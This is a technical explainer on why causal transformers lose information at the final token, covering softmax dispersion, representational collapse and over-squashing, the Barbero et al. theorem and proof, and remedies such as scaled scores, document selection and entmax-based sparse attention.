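# Over-squashing and representational collapse at the final token of causal transformers

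## How a causal transformer predicts from its last position

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most such models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that turn each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and update these vectors through a stack of layers. The model predicts the next token from only one of these vectors, the one at the last position after the last layer, or final vector for short. Any information the model uses from the prompt has to reach the final vector, however long the prompt is.

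In *Transformers need glasses!* (NeurIPS 2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues analyse mathematically how much of a prompt the final vector can carry. They claim that certain pairs of different prompts give final vectors that come arbitrarily close to each other as the prompts get longer, until a computer with limited numerical precision can no longer tell them apart. They also claim that the final vector can lose its sensitivity to particular input tokens. A similar problem, called over-squashing, occurs in graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Barbero and colleagues offer both effects as explanations for the trouble that language models have with counting and copying. Their analysis assumes neither unlimited precision nor "hard" attention that picks out exactly one token, unlike much of the earlier theory about what transformers can compute.

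### One prompt through the network

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", with each word treated as one token, the model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every entry in its vocabulary. This gives five vectors, $x_1$ to $x_5$. A positional encoding supplies the word order. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding, while many newer models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position. Without a positional encoding, a single attention step would ignore the order of the tokens it reads.

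The five vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has an attention step and an MLP step. Before each step, the model normalises every vector by rescaling its entries to a standard size. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Another version, RMSNorm, needs less compute because it leaves out the subtraction.

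Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The model multiplies each normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ measures how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

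$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i.$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) expresses this rule as a matrix that adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes that position's weight zero after the softmax.

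Suppose that at position 5, the word "is", the scores for the five words are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 3.1% for "The", 23.0% for "capital", 3.1% for "of", 62.4% for "France" and 8.4% for "is". A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. No visible token gets a weight of exactly zero, however poorly its key matches.

Position 5 now receives the average of the five value vectors, weighted by these shares. A real layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side with separate matrices, and adds up their results. The model adds the sum to the vector that the position already had, and this addition is the residual connection. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, then computes a further update, which the model adds in the same way. With $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position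 $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$ (so that $x_i^{(0)}$ is the input vector), one layer is

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}, \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = z_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}\big(\text{norm}(z_i^{(\ell)})\big).$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, and $W_O^h$ is a learned matrix that maps a head's result back to the dimension of $x_i$. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own matrices.

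### Why the prediction depends on one vector

After the last layer, the model normalises once more to produce the final vector $y_n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. It multiplies $y_n$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these numbers into next-token probabilities.

The model can predict the next token at every position, and in training it does. In the pseudocode for GPT-type models in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), the output at position $t$ is a prediction of token $t+1$, and the training loss adds up the errors over all positions. The generation procedure uses only the last column of the output, samples a token from it, appends that token to the prompt and repeats. It ignores the earlier columns because the causal mask limits each position to the tokens up to and including its own. The vector at position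 4 depends only on "The capital of France", so it yields a guess at the word after "France", which the prompt already contains. Only position 5 has access to the whole prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which reads hidden states with linear probes, accordingly treats the activation at the last prompt token as the only state from which the model can produce the next token.

A decomposition in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, makes it easier to see where the rest of the prompt comes in. Because every step adds its result to the vector already there, the numbers before the last softmax are a sum (leaving the final normalisation aside):

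$$W_U\Big(x_n^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell,h} \text{Attn}_n^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} \text{MLP}_n^{\ell}\Big).$$

The term $x_n^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the last token, here "is". The MLP terms transform only information already at position 5. Information about "France" can therefore reach position 5 only through the attention terms, and if they bring in too little, no other term can make up for it.

Information about "capital" can reach position 5 directly or indirectly. Position 5 can attend to "capital" in any layer, or it can attend to position 4 after position 4 has taken up information about "capital" in an earlier layer. Each such route, running from layer to layer and never backwards in the text, is a causal path. The number of causal paths from a token to the last position depends on the token's position, which is an important point in the 2024 analysis.

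### What the last position can draw on

It is tempting to picture the model as reading from left to right and packing all it has read into one running memory. That is a fair description of a recurrent neural network, which Arroyo and colleagues define by the update

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

After token $t$, such a network stores all it retains of the text in the vector $h_t$, whose size doesn't grow with the text. The network can't recover a detail that $h_t$ has lost.

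A transformer instead keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions, for every layer, in a KV cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases of its use. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it processes one new token per step. It computes that token's query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the cached keys. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the computation per step grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas recomputing everything would make it grow quadratically. The cached entries remain valid because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions.

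When a model copies a string of 200 digits, its final vector never has to contain all 200. It only has to determine the next digit. Once the model writes that digit, there is a new last position, whose query can attend to the same stored states again. Results about the limits of the final vector therefore apply to one prediction at a time. A prediction can fail even when the cache holds the necessary information intact, because that information may not reach the final vector.

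However, the model can read the stored states only through softmax averages over all visible positions. Tasks also differ in how many readings they allow. For example, a model that must immediately state how many ones a string contains has to get the first digit right from a single final vector, without any intermediate steps written down. Word order also matters because, when the question comes at the end of a prompt, the causal mask prevents all earlier states from using it, so only the last few positions can select what is relevant to it.

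Some recent models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B, alternate attention layers with recurrent ones (Fu, Liu and colleagues, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). The attention layers keep a KV cache as usual. In the recurrent layers, many tokens contribute to the same entries of a fixed-size state, so no entry belongs to a particular token. The proofs of Barbero and colleagues concern models with attention in every layer, so applying them to these hybrids would require further argument.

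### Three effects with similar names

The literature on lost information in transformers uses several terms that sound alike, and authors do not always use them in the same way.

Representational collapse occurs when the distance between the vectors at the last positions of two different prompts shrinks towards zero as the prompts grow. For example, suppose one prompt ends in a string of 1,000 ones and another in a string of 1,001, with each digit a separate token. If their final vectors have nearly converged, the model processes a question about the number of ones in nearly the same way for both prompts, although the right answers differ.

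In rank collapse, the vectors at different positions of a single prompt become alike. A toy case with two positions and one number at each shows how averaging causes this. Let the numbers be 0 and 8. The mask lets position 1 attend only to itself, so it stays at 0. Position 2 gives half its weight to each position and goes from 8 to 4 in the first layer, then to 2, then to 1. When all the vectors are equal, the matrix they form has rank one, which gives rank collapse its name. (The corresponding term for graph networks is over-smoothing.) The toy case has no residual connection and no MLP. For attention alone, *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) cites a proof that the collapse is doubly exponential in the number of layers, far faster than the halving here. Residual connections counteract the collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) deliberately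 produced it in small transformers by weakening their residual connections.

Over-squashing concerns how much an input influences an output. Suppose a prompt begins with "The code is 7", continues with a long unrelated text and ends by asking for the code. The sensitivity of the final vector to the "7" is how far that vector moves, relative to the size of the change, when the input vector of "7" changes slightly. Formally, it is the size of the derivative $\partial y_n / \partial x_i^{(0)}$, where $i$ is the position of the "7". If the only link were one attention step that spread its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens and passed the values on unchanged, a change of size 1 in the input vector would change the final vector by 0.001. Sensitivity is measured on a single prompt, and it can be low even when the vectors at the other positions differ greatly from one another.

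*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proves that rank collapse implies representational collapse and is the stronger condition. It also links rank collapse to model depth and representational collapse to longer prompts. This distinction is useful but doesn't always hold, because *Mind the Gap*, an analysis of attention layers with random weights, finds a "rank collapse in width" that occurs as the context gets longer.

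Over-squashing and representational collapse, the two terms in the 2024 paper, are easy to confuse but describe different things. Over-squashing concerns derivatives, which describe what happens when the vector of an existing token changes slightly. Changing existing tokens cannot turn a string of 1,000 ones into a string of 1,001, because the longer string has an extra token. Low sensitivity to each token therefore does not prove that two prompts of different lengths collapse. Collapse also does not imply low sensitivity to every token, since two final vectors can be almost identical while both respond strongly to a change in the prompts' shared first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the two terms as names for one thing, and illustrates it with two sequences that differ only in their last token.

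## Why softmax attention spreads thin in long prompts, and what changing the softmax does

The final vector takes in earlier tokens only through weighted averages, so a token with an attention weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to it. In a short prompt, softmax can give one token most of the weight. In a longer prompt, the same score produces a smaller weight, because every extra token adds a positive number to the softmax denominator. In this effect, called dispersion, every weight shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows, provided the scores stay within fixed limits.

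### An upper limit on every weight

Suppose that all scores at the last position lie between $-B$ and $B$. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^{B}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{-B}$. Hence

$$\alpha_{nj} = \frac{e^{s_{nj}}}{\sum_{w \le n} e^{s_{nw}}} \le \frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}.$$

If $B$ stays fixed, doubling the prompt length halves this limit. By a similar argument, every weight is at least $e^{-2B}/n$, so all weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$, up to a constant factor.

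For short prompts the limit is too generous to be informative. With $B = 5$ it exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches about 22,000. An exact calculation is possible when one relevant token scores $g$ points above all the others and the others tie. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}.$$

To keep a weight of 1/2, the token needs $e^{g} = n - 1$, that is, a gap of $\ln(n-1)$.

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight of the relevant token at a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 1/2 |
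|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 |

The required gap grows slowly, by 4.6 points for every hundredfold increase in length. But a model whose gap stays at 5 will give the token almost no attention in a long enough prompt.

Dispersion reduces the weight on each token as the prompt grows, but the combined weight of a group of tokens can hold steady if the group grows in proportion. If 1% of the tokens are relevant and each scores 5 points above the rest, together they get about 60% of the weight at any length. A model can therefore still answer a question about the general subject of a long text even when it fails to find a single code number in it.

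### What keeps the scores down

The calculation assumes that the scores have fixed limits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers with a finite vocabulary, using a technique inspired by the work of Barbero and colleagues. A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so they all lie in a closed, bounded region. An MLP computes a continuous function, so it maps such a region to another closed, bounded region. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them. After any number of layers, the queries and keys therefore lie in regions whose size doesn't depend on prompt length, so their dot products have fixed limits too. This means that for any threshold above zero, there is a prompt length beyond which no token's weight exceeds it in any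 head that attends to the whole prompt. Rotary encoding doesn't change this, because rotating queries and keys doesn't change their lengths.

The theorem doesn't specify at what length the trouble starts. That depends on the spread $\delta$, the difference between the highest and the lowest score. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, Veličković and colleagues show that

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert \max_i \lVert x_i\rVert,$$

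where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, and $y$ and $x_i$ are the vectors that enter these matrices. Normalisation before the attention step holds the lengths of $y$ and $x_i$ in check. What remains is the size of the learned matrices, so a head can only become sharper if its weights grow.

They also measured the spread in two of Google's open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. In Gemma 7B, the average was 5.82 and the maximum 32.74. At this length, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight, even in the best case, where all other tokens have the lowest score. In the same best case, a spread of 14.78 would allow a weight of 1/2 in a prompt of 2.6 million tokens. The architecture thus permits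 gaps large enough for any prompt in current use, and some heads have spreads that large. It is less clear that training will produce such a gap for the token that matters.

Training on short prompts does little to widen an already large gap between the relevant token's score and the others. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a gap of 12 gives the relevant token a weight of 0.994. If the training loss is the negative logarithm of that weight, its slope with respect to the gap is only 0.006, so learning nearly stops. At a million tokens, the same gap gives a weight of 0.14. Veličković and colleagues suggest that this vanishing slope and errors in the training labels are two reasons for the moderate spreads they found. Larger parameter values also encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong token more likely to get the highest score.

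In their main experiment, they trained a small network with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random number between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to name the label of the item with the largest number. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The attention weights were sharply concentrated at 16 items but became nearly uniform in large sets.

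In this experiment, a larger set would make the maximum harder to identify even if the attention weights did not disperse. The average gap between the largest and second-largest of $n$ random numbers is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The top two scores therefore move closer together as the set grows, and the head has to make a finer comparison.

A partial remedy is to divide all scores by a temperature below 1, which widens every gap between them. An adaptive version sets the temperature based on the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Without any retraining, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains are statistically significant but small. A temperature of zero, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring item, would do harm wherever the wrong item has the highest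 score.

In Gemma 2B, adding the adaptive temperature only at inference didn't work on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty algorithms written as text. Numbers there often take up several tokens, but the temperature formula was fitted for a head that should select only one. When the model also used the adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, it beat an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B on nearly all the algorithms, with exceptions such as Heapsort and Bubble Sort. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

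### A million tokens of documents in one prompt

The most detailed measurements inside a language model come from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to act as a search engine. Each prompt contains documents labelled with random four-digit codes and ends with a query. The model must write the code of the document that answers the query, called the gold document. Each document's tokens attend only within that document, while the query attends to everything, so the softmax covers many tokens only for the query and the answer. The model, called BlockSearch, was trained with 256 documents at a time and tested with up to 10,000.

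On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, BlockSearch named the right document first for 95.8% of queries among 500 documents, 43.8% among 2,500, 18.8% among 5,000 and 0.2% among 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens). The researchers also trained a dense retriever, which turns each text into one vector and ranks documents by their similarity to the query, from the same Qwen model. It scored 95.5%, 52.8%, 38.5% and 20.2% at the same four sizes.

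A dense retriever doesn't compute a softmax over the collection when it ranks documents, so its decline must have another cause. One is that the larger collections are harder as well as longer. The full collection contains up to 24 deceptively similar documents for each query, and the smaller collections include only a random subset of them. Dispersion is needed to explain why BlockSearch fell so much further than the dense retriever.

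Gollapudi and colleagues looked for the cause at the last token of the query, just before the model writes the first digit. With 500 documents, evidence about the right document builds up over layers 11 to 20, and the choice of the first digit emerges at layer 19. They split that layer's attention output into the part from the gold document and the part from everything else. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the length of the gold part relative to the whole output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The whole output shrank by only 36%, so the layer was still adding a large vector to the last position, but most of its content now came from the wrong documents.

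Individual heads retained information that the model could not use. With 2,500 documents, at least one head at layer 19 scored the gold document highest for 51% of queries. With 5,000 documents, the share was 33%, well above the 18.8% of queries the model answered correctly. By 10,000 documents, the heads' share had also fallen, to 8%.

Length alone explains only part of the collapse. In the six heads of layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal, the gold document's share of the attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds against all other documents together fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew 20-fold, which with unchanged scores would have cut the odds by a factor of 20 and left the gold document with a share of about 0.19. The remaining factor of 140 comes from its scores falling relative to those of the other documents. On a logarithmic scale, dispersion in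 the strict sense, with steady scores and more tokens, accounts for 3.00 of the 7.94 units. The paper's general conclusion that attention dilution is the primary bottleneck covers both effects.

Dilution may itself have caused the fall in scores. Since documents can't attend to one another, the gold document's keys hardly change when the collection grows. The document's highest score still fell from 25.3 to 13.9, so the query vector at layer 19 must have changed. The query would have become less specific if earlier layers had already mixed in content from thousands of irrelevant documents. Consistent with this, the attention outputs for different queries became much more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90. However, the measurements don't show which change came first, and the similar documents may have contributed.

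The same pattern appeared in a second model, SmolLM2-360M, where the gold part fell from 0.64 of the output to 0.00. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, dropped from 95.0% to 16.2% correct on MS MARCO. Its weights aren't public, so this result shows that performance declined but not why.

### Scores that grow with the length of the prompt

If fixed limits on the scores cause dispersion, one remedy is to let the limits grow with the prompt. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. A token that scores $g$ points above $n-1$ tied tokens then has the weight

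$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sg}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-sg}}.$$

If $g$ is greater than $1/s$, the weight approaches 1 as the prompt grows. If $g$ is smaller, the weight still approaches zero, but more slowly. With $s = 0.43$, the threshold is about 2.3. The gap of 5 that gave a weight of 0.00015 at a million tokens now gives a weight of almost exactly 1. A gap of 2 gives 0.34 at 100 tokens and 0.13 at a million. The required gap no longer grows with prompt length, so a model can learn it from short prompts.

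The logarithm has some empirical support. Nakanishi let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. The method adds only 144 parameters to that model and one multiplication of each query vector.

For the main comparison, Nakanishi trained models of this size on 1,024-token texts and tested them on much longer ones. The models with scaled scores predicted long texts better and could retrieve a seven-digit number from a prompt about ten times the training length. The standard model could retrieve the number only from short prompts. In the 8,000-token example Nakanishi examined, none of the standard model's heads gave the number a meaningful share of attention.

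The comparison probably overstates how much dispersion hurt the standard model. Before the long tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary encoding by a factor of 50 without further training. The standard model then got worse even on short texts, so its failures on long texts come from both dispersion and a greater sensitivity to the new setting.

Adding the scaling to a finished model helps less than training with it from the start. When Nakanishi added it after pretraining, the model got worse at short texts and was far worse at retrieval than one that had it throughout. A model that used it only for the last eighth of pretraining predicted text almost as well as one trained with it from the start, but its retrieval was still much weaker. A variant with an extra learned constant beside $s \log n$ fitted the training data better but did worse on long prompts, so training loss is a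 poor guide for choosing between the variants.

In BlockSearch, scaled scores raised accuracy on 10,000 MS MARCO documents from 0.2% to 16.5%. They increased the gold document's share of attention at layer 19 elevenfold, but only to about 0.02. Scaling also multiplies the scores of misleading documents, so when one of them outscores the gold document, scaling widens its lead. Gollapudi and colleagues found that, with scaling, the gold document's highest score rose with the size of the collection, but the combined pull of all other documents rose more.

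Attention scores can also be scaled too much. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which excessive scaling makes each token attend only to itself, so attention no longer moves information between tokens. With weak scaling, the vectors of all tokens collapse to a single direction, a form of rank collapse. The boundary between the two regimes lies at a multiplier of order $\log n$. Chen and colleagues see this as a justification for the attention scaling in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the context of trained models.

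The right multiplier depends on how the scores are distributed, so it isn't always $\log n$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) contrasts deterministic theories, which give $\log n$, with theories that assume Gaussian randomness and give about $\sqrt{\log n}$. A simple case makes the smaller multiplier plausible. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean when $n$ is 100 and about 4.9 when $n$ is a million. If scores behave this way, the gap between the top score and the average already widens as the prompt grows, so a smaller multiplier is enough.

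### Attention that leaves tokens out

The bound on the weights also depends on every token having a positive term in the denominator. If most tokens drop out of the softmax, the prompt can grow without diluting the weights on the rest. Gollapudi and colleagues tried this with whole documents. At layer 16, their modified model, BlockSearch, scores each document by its best-matching token in every head and adds up the results. Only the 256 documents with the highest totals remain visible from layer 17 onwards. BlockSearch was trained with 256 documents, so the softmax in its later layers covers about as many documents as it did in training. With 10,000 MS MARCO documents in the prompt, the gold document was among the 256 kept for 96.2% of queries.

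The table shows the percentage of queries for which each method returned a correct document first, in the largest collection of each dataset. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are also question-answering datasets. LIMIT consists of short biographies and questions about them, such as who likes a certain kind of tree.

| Method | Natural Questions (8,607 documents) | MS MARCO (10,000) | HotpotQA (10,000) | LIMIT (10,000) |
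|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With scaled scores | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 1.3 |
| With document selection | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 | – |
| With both | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 | 13.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 | 2.9 |

The paper's running text has slightly different MS MARCO and HotpotQA figures, 17.8 for scaled scores and 20.0 and 74.5 for the combination. A learned constant in the denominator, which works like an attention sink, reached only 2.5 on MS MARCO.

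Both changes recover most of what BlockSearch had lost to the dense retriever, which supports the diagnosis. Performance still depends on length, and on LIMIT the combined version fell from 50.1% among 46 documents to 13.5% among 10,000. It also did poorly on three tasks where the query and document are indirectly connected. In its best result on these tasks, 2.9% of the right documents were among the first five answers, against 5.7% for the dense retriever.

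Selection also cuts the time to answer a query over 10,000 documents from 4.51 seconds to 0.84, although with 500 documents the extra step took more time than it saved. Memory use remains the main drawback. The stored keys and values for the MS MARCO collection take up about 101 GiB, compared with about 20 MB for a dense retriever's index. Before either change, training only for retrieval had also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 40.2 to 33.6.

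Keeping a fixed number of documents or tokens assumes that every query needs the same amount of context. Entmax, a family of functions that can replace softmax, avoids this by letting the scores decide how many tokens to keep. It gives token $j$ the weight

$$\big[(a-1)\,s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(a-1)},$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero, the number $\tau$ makes the weights sum to 1, and $a > 1$ controls how readily zeros occur. As $a$ approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax.

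With $a = 1.5$, a token that scores at least 2 points above all the others gets all the weight, however many others there are. If the gap $g$ is smaller and the others tie, the token gets at least $(g/2)^2$ of the weight, so a gap of 1 gives it at least a quarter at any length. Under softmax, a gap of 1 would give it 0.00027% of the weight at a million tokens.

Entmax doesn't help when many tokens tie for the highest score: a thousand tied tokens get a weight of a thousandth each, as they would under softmax. If a misleading token scores far enough above the relevant one, the relevant token gets a weight of exactly zero. Small changes to its key or value then have no effect on that head's output, so training gets no gradient through that head to show that the token should have counted. Ordinary entmax attention also computes every query-key product, so the zeros save little time by themselves.

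Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, reduce this overhead by applying entmax to chunks of text. Their method summarises the keys in each chunk in one vector, uses entmax to select a varying number of chunks for each query, and then applies softmax to the tokens in the selected chunks. The chunk weights from the first stage also influence the second, so training can improve both. They prove that the selection step avoids dispersion if the number of chunks with nonzero weight grows more slowly than the total number of chunks. They cite earlier work by Vasylenko and colleagues to justify using entmax in long prompts.

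To test the method, three MiniCPM-4 language models were trained further on texts of 16,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks of the same length, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 with about three quarters of the context left out. Full softmax attention scored 85.3, and two methods that keep a fixed number of chunks scored 78.9 and 55.0. The gap from full attention was wider on the hardest variant of the search for one item among many similar ones, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86 against 96 and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 26 against 48. The largest speed-up in text generation was 3.36-fold, at 96,000 tokens with about 94% of the chunks skipped. But skipping so many chunks lowers accuracy. At about 90%, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4 on HELMET, another long-context benchmark, compared with 47.7 for full attention.

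Huang and colleagues also took the models trained with DashAttention and ran them with ordinary softmax over all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 86.7 on RULER, higher than both the same model with DashAttention and the model that had used full softmax throughout. Softmax could evidently still concentrate attention well enough at 16,000 tokens, a length these models had seen in training, and the sparse method's advantage at inference was speed. BlockSearch, by contrast, collapsed on collections about 40 times larger than those it was trained on.

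## The representational collapse theorem, step by step

Dispersion limits how much any one token can add to an attention output. Barbero and colleagues apply this to two prompts that are identical except that the longer one repeats the last token once more. They prove that the two prompts' final-token vectors converge as the shared text grows. The theorem is narrower than some descriptions suggest, and one of its assumptions may not hold for rotary encoding.

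### What the theorem covers

Take a text of $n-1$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_{n-1}$, followed by a token $a$. The two prompts are

$$P = (t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}, a), \qquad P^* = (t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}, a, a).$$

The theorem has two conditions. All token vectors must stay within a bounded region, and the influence of the positional encoding must fade to zero as the distance between two tokens grows. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a length beyond which

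$$\big\lVert x_n^{(L)} - x_{n+1}^{*(L)} \big\rVert_1 < \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, the star marks the longer prompt, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two vectors. These are the vectors before the last normalisation. Since normalisation is a continuous function, the final vectors converge as well.

Because of the causal mask, later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the first $n$ positions have the same vectors in both prompts, in every layer. The last vector of $P$ is also the second-to-last vector of $P^*$. The theorem therefore means that if a long text ends with the same token twice, the last two positions end up with nearly the same vector.

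As the two final vectors converge, both can still contain detailed information about $t_1$ to $t_{n-1}$, and only the effect of one more $a$ disappears. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't predict the length at which a particular model will confuse the two prompts.

### The proof

Consider the first layer, with a single attention head and the output matrix left out. The last position of each prompt receives a weighted average of value vectors, plus its own previous vector through the residual connection. Subtracting one result from the other gives

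$$z_n - z_{n+1}^* = \sum_{i<n} (\alpha_{n,i} - \alpha_{n+1,i}^*)\, v_i + (\alpha_{n,n} - \alpha_{n+1,n}^* - \alpha_{n+1,n+1}^*)\, v_a + (x_a - x_a).$$

The last bracket is the contribution of the residual connections. It is zero because both prompts end in $a$. If no value vector is longer than 1, the remaining difference is at most

$$\sum_{i \le n} \big|\alpha_{n,i} - \alpha_{n+1,i}^*\big| + \alpha_{n+1,n+1}^*.$$

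Barbero and colleagues show that both parts shrink to zero.

Their Lemma B.1 is about the weight of the added token, $\alpha_{n+1,n+1}^*$. Inserting a score into a list lowers the weight of the last entry, and that weight goes to zero as the list grows because of dispersion.

Lemma B.2 shows that if two lists of $n$ bounded scores have corresponding entries that converge further along the lists, the total difference between their softmax weights tends to zero as $n$ grows. The proof splits the lists at a fixed point $n_0$. Beyond $n_0$, corresponding scores are almost equal, so they produce almost equal terms. Before $n_0$, the scores may differ noticeably, but the number of such entries is fixed while the softmax denominator keeps growing, so their share of the total weight tends to zero.

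With a relative positional encoding, the differences that persist as the prompt grows are among the most recent tokens, whereas Lemma B.2 allows them only among the earliest. A relative encoding depends on the distance between two tokens, and the extra $a$ puts every earlier token one step further from the last position. If positional information fades with distance, a change from 5,000 to 5,001 steps has almost no effect. But for the token just before the final $a$, the distance changes from 1 to 2, which can change its score no matter how long the prompt is.

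This mismatch is easy to repair because the sum of the differences doesn't depend on the order in which the tokens are counted. Suppose that all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, and that for tokens at least $r_0$ steps back the two scores differ by at most $\eta$. A direct calculation then gives

$$\sum_{i \le n} \big|\alpha_{n,i} - \alpha_{n+1,i}^*\big| + \alpha_{n+1,n+1}^* \;\le\; \frac{2(r_0+1)\,e^{2B}}{n} + 2\,(e^{\eta} - 1).$$

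The first term covers the recent tokens and the added $a$, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. Choosing a large enough $r_0$ makes the second term as small as desired, provided positional influence fades with distance.

After the first attention step, the two last vectors are close but no longer identical. The MLP is continuous, so it maps close vectors to close vectors. In the next layer, the two queries therefore differ slightly, which adds a small amount to $\eta$, and the residual terms nearly cancel instead of cancelling exactly. The argument then repeats layer by layer, which Barbero and colleagues cover in one sentence as a simple induction. Each layer can enlarge the difference by some factor, so a deeper network may need a longer prompt before its final vectors come equally close.

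The cancellation in the first layer also depends on where the positional signal enters the model. In the theorem, the signal affects only the attention scores, as in rotary encoding. GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so the final tokens of the two sequences, at positions $n$ and $n+1$, start with different vectors. The residual connection passes this difference on, and no step in the proof removes it.

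### An example with uniform attention

The convergence is easiest to see in a single layer that gives all tokens equal weight. Suppose that a prompt contains $m = 10$ other tokens, such as the words of a question, followed by $n$ ones. Let the value vector of each token be a single number, 1 for a one and 0 for any other token. The attention output is then the share of ones, $n/(m+n)$, and one more one changes it by

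$$\frac{n+1}{m+n+1} - \frac{n}{m+n} = \frac{m}{(m+n)(m+n+1)}.$$

| Ones in the shorter prompt | Attention output | Output with one more | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80000 | 0.80392 | 0.0039 |
| 100 | 0.90909 | 0.90991 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.99010 | 0.99011 | 0.00001 |

The residual connection adds the same 1 to both outputs, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. With exact arithmetic the two outputs would always differ, and a later layer could in principle amplify the difference, but rounding removes it if it is small enough.

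The change falls roughly as $1/n^2$, faster than it would from dispersion alone. It equals the new token's weight, $1/(m+n+1)$, times the difference between the token's value and the current average. With 1,000 ones among 1,010 tokens, the average is already 0.99, so another 1 hardly moves it. If half of the 1,010 tokens were ones and half were zeros, another 1 would change the average by 0.0005, about 50 times as much. Strings of a single repeated token are therefore an especially unfavourable case.

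Larger differences in the number of ones remain distinguishable in longer sequences. The outputs for 1,000 and 2,000 ones differ by 0.005, about 500 times the difference between the outputs for 1,000 and 1,001 ones. A model of this kind could therefore still represent the rough quantity when it can no longer represent the exact count.

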